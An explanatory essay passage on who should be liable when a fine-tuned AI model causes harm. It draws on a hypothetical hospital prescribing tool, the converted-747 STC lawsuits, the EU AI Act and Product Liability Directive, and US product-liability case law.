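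Neither proposal is designed for the hospital supplier. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluation only for developers that, over three years, have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the narrow coverage is meant to spare smaller companies. Under the bill, if a developer releases a frontier model's weights or newly allows customers to fine-tune it, and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a report on the model. But the bill does not require anyone to check what a small modifier then does with it.

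## Who answers for harm caused by a modified model

If no regulator or evaluator examines a small firm's modified model, the firm may be careful mainly because it could have to pay for any harm the model causes. But the firm that pays may not be the one that could have prevented the harm, or the one that had to prove the model safe.

Suppose a doctor uses the prescribing tool for a feverish child whose weight is missing from the record. The base model would have prompted the doctor to enter it, but the fine-tuned model drafts an adult dose of paracetamol. The doctor, at the end of a night shift, signs the draft, and the overdose damages the child's liver.

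The hospital, the supplier and the original developer could each have prevented this. The hospital could have had a pharmacist check the draft. The supplier could have blocked children's prescriptions that lacked a weight. The developer, if it knew, could have warned customers that fine-tuning can have this effect. Only the supplier had to prove the medical device safe, because the supplier put it on the market. That duty is separate from liability, the legal duty to compensate the child. The parents will probably claim against the hospital first, since they have never heard of the other two. The hospital may then try to recover the money from the supplier, and the supplier from the developer.

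An STC shows that the FAA accepted the applicant's proof that the modified aircraft meets airworthiness standards, but it doesn't settle who pays for harm if that proof was wrong.

### The lawsuits over the converted 747s

GATX-Airlog had no engineering staff and relied on Hayes International, later Pemco Aeroplex, to design its 747 conversion and obtain the STCs, which Airlog then took over. After the FAA cut the permitted payload in 1996, the aircraft's owners sued Airlog, and Airlog sued its contractor and the government. The claims below come mainly from the annual report of GATX Capital, whose subsidiary was a partner in Airlog (*Form 10-K*, 2000).

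| Claimant | Defendant | Amount claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evergreen (three aircraft) | Airlog and GATX Capital | About $160 million | Settlement in 2001, after a jury had found against Airlog |
| Kalitta Air, which took over another airline's claim (two aircraft) | Airlog, GATX Capital and others | $480 million, before trebling | Jury award of $47.5 million plus interest, then a settlement |
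| General Electric Capital (three aircraft) | Airlog, GATX Capital and others | About $100 million | Settlement before trial |
| Tower Air (one aircraft) | Airlog, GATX Capital and others | More than $25 million | Settlement before trial |
| Bank of New York (one aircraft) | Airlog, GATX Capital and others | About $19 million | Settlement before trial |
| Airlog and GATX Capital | Pemco Aeroplex | Repair and legal costs, and any damages they had to pay | Airlog dropped several claims in 2000, including professional negligence |
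| Airlog | United States, for the FAA's approval | More than $8.3 million | Dismissal in 1999, upheld in 2002 |
| Kalitta Air | Central Texas Airborne Systems, which had worked on its aircraft | Lost business and profits | Jury verdict of no negligence, upheld in 2013 |

The owners succeeded mainly because a jury found in February 2001 that Airlog had breached its warranties and fraudulently failed to disclose information to the operators, according to GATX (2001). Airlog had by then settled claims over five of the ten aircraft. The trial covered the other five, so the settled claims must have been those of General Electric Capital, Tower and the Bank of New York. Norris reported that Airlog maintained no employee had acted unlawfully. GATX's *Form 10-Q* (2001) shows $141 million in payments related to litigation settlement in nine months, many times the cost of the engineering repair.

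The form of the contract also affected how long Evergreen had to sue. The court treated Evergreen's purchase of one converted aircraft as a sale of goods, and a four-year time limit barred the warranty claim for that aircraft. Evergreen already owned the other two aircraft when Airlog converted them. The court treated those conversions as services, for which the time limit did not start until Evergreen knew, or should have known, of the breach.

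Airlog's case against the government depended on how Hayes had shown that the design was strong enough. Hayes compared each section of the converted aircraft with a similar section of an aircraft the FAA had already approved, which was cheaper than calculating the loads. According to Airlog, the FAA accepted this method in 1986, but the two designs later proved too different for the comparison to work. In *GATX/Airlog Co. v. United States* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that choosing which data to accept was a policy judgement, for which nobody can sue the government even if its staff were negligent. The court relied on a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that manufacturers have the duty to ensure that aircraft meet the rules, while the FAA polices compliance through spot checks.

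Kalitta's last case lasted much longer. Kalitta had no contract with Central Texas Airborne Systems, and California law generally does not let a claimant recover purely financial losses caused by negligence. In *Kalitta Air, L.L.C. v. Central Texas Airborne Systems Inc* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed an exception if the two companies had a "special relationship", which depends on six factors such as how foreseeable the harm was. Whether they had one never needed an answer, because the jury at a third trial found no negligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kalitta Air, LLC v. Central Texas Airborne Systems, Inc*. Kalitta had argued that Hayes would have added a reinforcing plate if Central Texas had investigated whether the design needed one. Central Texas produced evidence that Hayes had deliberately left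 the plate out, so asking about it might have changed nothing. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Kalitta Air L.L.C. v. Central Texas Airborne System Inc* (2013), almost 18 years after the FAA's directive.

GATX Capital does not mention any claim against Boeing in its account. That fits the STC system, under which the company that sells a change answers for it. The cases are weaker evidence about who answers for injuries to people, since the owners were claiming lost money and had contracts to rely on. A hospital that had to withdraw a faulty prescribing tool would be in much the same position as the airlines, with a contract claim against the supplier and probably none against the original developer.

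### Making the original developer answer for foreseeable modifications

The argument for this division is that the developer can predict the common modifications and has the money and skill to guard against them, and that anyone who modifies the model could otherwise undo the effect of rules imposed on the developer. Williams and colleagues develop the last point in detail. A regulator might require a developer to train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, but a modifier could then remove the refusals. If the rules applied only to the developer's main business, the developer could even set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on data that the developer itself is barred from using.

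They therefore expect that developers will need a duty to limit the risks from modification. A developer would have to consider likely modifications in its risk assessment, identify which ones make the risk unacceptable, and add safeguards where feasible. It could check the identity of customers who want to fine-tune, limit what they may change, monitor the results, and leave a margin in its safety case for improvements that others might make. Several developers already do some of this. The regulator would also have only a few well-resourced companies to supervise.

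Each premise has a weakness. A developer can predict that somebody will fine-tune its model on clinical notes, but not that these particular notes will stop the model from prompting for a patient's weight. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the safeguards are impractical for open weights, and that customers may get around them even when the developer keeps the weights. A developer that must answer for every modification may also forbid them all, or store customers' conversations for long periods to watch for problems.

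Supporters of open models made similar objections to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from those models and most modified versions of them. A modifier would have taken over this duty only if it spent more than $10 million on a very large fine-tune. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which a customer might put in a blender or a bomb. Bommasani and colleagues warned in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024) that liability for downstream harm would fall hardest on open developers, because they cannot control what others do with the weights.

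Ng's comparison works well for the prescribing tool, whose danger comes from the wards where doctors use it. It works less well for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, because that ability comes from the original developer and the modifier may change only whether the model will use it.

Companies that sell access to their models complain instead that, under the EU's rules, a fine-tune below the compute threshold doesn't make the modifier responsible for the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original developer stays responsible for the modified version, although the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell it about the change. Orrick advises developers to require this notice in their contracts, along with audit rights and compensation for any fines that the modifier causes. A developer of open weights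 can hardly do this because, to keep its exemptions, it must let everyone modify the model freely, apart from narrow safety restrictions.

### Making the modifier answer for the change

An STC holder answers for its change and for the effects of that change on the rest of the aircraft. The same rule makes sense for AI if the modifier chose the change, can test the result, and can find out enough about the original model. The hospital supplier plainly chose its change. It also knows more than the developer about children's prescriptions, and Williams and colleagues note that harm from a modification for a specific field may be easier to foresee.

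The other conditions are less certain to hold. A modifier may weaken a safeguard without realising, or lack the access it needs to repair it. Williams and colleagues give these as reasons for not regulating modifiers directly at first. They also worry about enforcement, because modifiers range from hobbyists to multinationals. Compliance would be disproportionately expensive for small firms, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules, expecting not to be caught. If thousands of inexperienced firms had to write safety cases, the general quality of safety cases might fall.

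They would therefore regulate modifiers only where doing so would reduce an unacceptable risk meaningfully more than duties on the developer alone would. A simple test for this is hard to find. A table in Williams and colleagues' preprint lists possible criteria with their faults. The modifier's revenue, for example, is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk.

These objections apply more to inspecting modifiers in advance than to holding them liable afterwards. Liability requires no register of firms or safety case for a harmless meeting summariser, but it works only if an injured person can prove what went wrong and the firm can pay. Williams and colleagues doubt that claimants could easily prove a developer's carelessness without its records, and expect courts to adapt slowly. A supplier with six employees may also go bankrupt after one serious claim, so hospitals would be wise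 to check its insurance as well as its test results.

### Making the deployer answer for the use

The hospital decides which patients the tool is used for, who checks its drafts and when to switch it off. If the hospital ignores an instruction to use the tool only for adults, it should be responsible for any resulting harm, much as an airline is responsible for overloading a freighter.

The hospital may also be the only party that can see how several products interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and its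 performance may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification or broken a rule.

The main objection to holding the deployer responsible is that controlling how a product is used does not make the deployer able to judge it. The doctor who signed the draft was supposed to catch the error, but users stop checking a tool that has been right several hundred times in a row. A supplier that relies on doctors as its safeguard should have to show that they notice such errors in practice. Otherwise, holding the deployer responsible lets the supplier pass its own testing problem to the doctor, who has the least time to solve it.

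### Sharing the liability

Under shared liability, the parents could claim the full amount from any responsible party, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. This suits harm caused by a combination of components. In the child's case, no single component was obviously faulty, so the parents might lose if they had to sue each company separately. The companies have the test results and can work out how much each contributed to the harm better than a family can.

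However, the richest company may pay for a poorer company's mistake, which gives the poorer one less reason to be careful. Sharing may also lead everyone to assume that somebody else is checking, as the six organisations in the Swissair project did. The 747 cases cast doubt on the premise that companies can divide responsibility efficiently. The companies involved had the engineering records, experienced lawyers and a known structural fault, and still spent years in court.

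It would help if the companies shared liability to the injured person but one named company had the duty to prove safety. The parents could then recover their losses without having to understand fine-tuning, and no company could claim that testing the finished product was another company's job.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs, and a modifier's duties depend on whether it has changed a general-purpose model or an AI system. A modifier that crosses the compute threshold becomes the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission, it then has to document only the modification and the new training data. Similarly, an STC holder does not have to certify the original aircraft again. But Orrick explains that if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version presumably has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and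 comply with the heavier duties for such models.

The hospital supplier is far below the threshold, so its main duties concern the finished system. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that system, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Article 25 covers firms that start from somebody else's system instead. The text in the European Commission's *Article 25* makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

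- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The hospital could therefore become a provider. If it bought a general assistant for writing letters and instructed it to recommend treatments, the change of purpose might be enough, even though no weights changed. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, for example a personnel department that uses a chatbot to compare applicants' CVs. His paper received support from several companies, including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a higher threshold, but such borderline cases do exist. The rule also assumes that somebody chooses a purpose, which may not be true of an AI agent that takes on a high-risk task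 by itself. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification.

Once a new firm becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. Amendments in July 2026 specified that it must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This goes beyond the standard documentation for general-purpose models. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement is easy to add, so cautious lawyers will probably include it with every product.

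Because the supplier started from a model, not a finished system, it depends on a different paragraph, which requires the supplier and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. The developer of a popular open model seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every firm that downloads it, and the Act does not specify what happens if the developer ignores a request for one.

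The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU laws, such as medical devices (Mayer Brown, 2026).

Liability will change sooner, because the new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Claims cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not lost revenue of the kind the airlines sought.

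The directive treats a firm as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A modification is substantial if product safety rules classify it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The supplier would count as a manufacturer even without this rule because it sells the finished tool under its own name, so the rule matters more for a hospital or consultant that alters the tool later.

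A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. Aviation makes a very similar distinction when it identifies the area affected by a change. A firm that added a drug list could use this defence by rerunning the case without the list and showing that the same error appears. A firm that fine-tuned the model would find the defence much harder to use, because training may have affected every behaviour. It would have to reproduce the error on a saved copy of the base model.

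The original developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. In the child's case, the developer would reply that the original model did prompt for weight. The parents could answer that a model without a warning about ordinary fine-tuning is defective, because the directive takes instructions and foreseeable use into account. No court has ruled on that argument. Developers of free and open-source software have a further defence if they supplied it outside commercial activity. A company that releases weights to attract customers for its paid services might not qualify.

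### What US law requires

State courts make most US product liability law, and they have long dealt with components and altered machines. Many follow the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under it, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially helped to integrate a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Selling a sound part to somebody who uses it badly is not enough. An original developer that only publishes weights would therefore be less exposed to liability than one whose engineers helped the supplier to fine-tune them.

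Manufacturers also have a defence if somebody substantially altered the product after its sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design. The same court limited this defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a 17-year-old had lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody removed its guard. The manufacturer knew that customers were removing the guards. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about a foreseeable alteration even when it is not liable for the altered design.

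The reasoning in *Liriano* fits fine-tuning well, because every large developer now knows that further training can weaken refusals. Under it, a developer would not answer for each customer's fine-tune, but might have to tell customers which safeguards to test again. A warning also costs far less than examining every modification.

No US court appears to have decided who is liable when one company's modification makes another's language model harmful. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable examples of such harm, partly because injuries are hard to trace to a modification. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot and died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that the chatbot's underlying model came from there. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the claim against Google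 as a component maker to proceed because the mother had alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling shows that an original developer can face such a claim, but the judge assessed only the allegations, not the evidence.

A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI products and would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as its developer.

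### A modifier that could not get the information

Suppose the supplier had asked the developer before the accident whether fine-tuning on clinical notes weakened any safety behaviour, and the developer had known that it did but refused to answer.

If the modifier alone is responsible for the change, the supplier pays in full for a fault that the developer knew about. If the developer is responsible for foreseeable modifications, the supplier may escape liability even though it went ahead without an answer. Neither result is satisfactory. An aviation regulator would not excuse an applicant even if the manufacturer had withheld its data, and Airlog remained bound by its warranties even though it lacked engineers.

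The supplier should therefore remain liable to the child. It knew it lacked the answer, and it could have found this fault with a few hundred test cases. But it should be able to recover part of the money from the developer, with a larger share for faults that are harder to find. If the behaviour appears only after an obscure phrase, a supplier that tested carefully might reasonably recover nearly everything. This gives developers a reason to answer specific questions without making them review every product, and gives suppliers a reason to put their questions in writing, because a supplier that never asked would have a weaker claim.

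A developer that does not know the answer should be able to say so without being penalized later. The supplier would then know it has to run the test itself.

### An anonymous modifier of open weights

Suppose somebody using a false name removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result. Thousands of people download it, and one of them uses it to hurt somebody. The modifier should answer for the change, but nobody can find them. The person who caused the injury is liable, but may be in prison or have no money. That leaves the original developer as the only party worth suing, even if it did nothing unusual.

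A developer's liability should depend on whether it was reasonable to release the weights, given that somebody would certainly try to remove the model's refusals, rather than on how easy the developer is to find. A developer should not be liable for each harmful copy if it tested a version without refusals, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and found that version not much more dangerous than models anyone could already download. A developer that skipped the test, or ignored an alarming result, has a much weaker defence. Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to modifiers, whom they might exempt if the developer has shown that its model poses no unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

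Better records would make more modifiers identifiable. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied its products and which businesses received them. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could keep similar records of the original model and their changes. Public model repositories could ask uploaders to identify themselves before hosting a modified version of a highly capable model, though a determined person would use another site.

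Lawsuits can also target the businesses that profit from such models. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to create fake nude images of real people. The city could not initially identify some of the operators. One operator settled in 2025. The city did not sue the developers of the underlying image models.

If the hospital supplier had built its tool on the anonymous upload, it should answer for that model as though it had made all the changes itself. The supplier could have chosen a version whose origin it knew, and the child's parents had no say in that choice.
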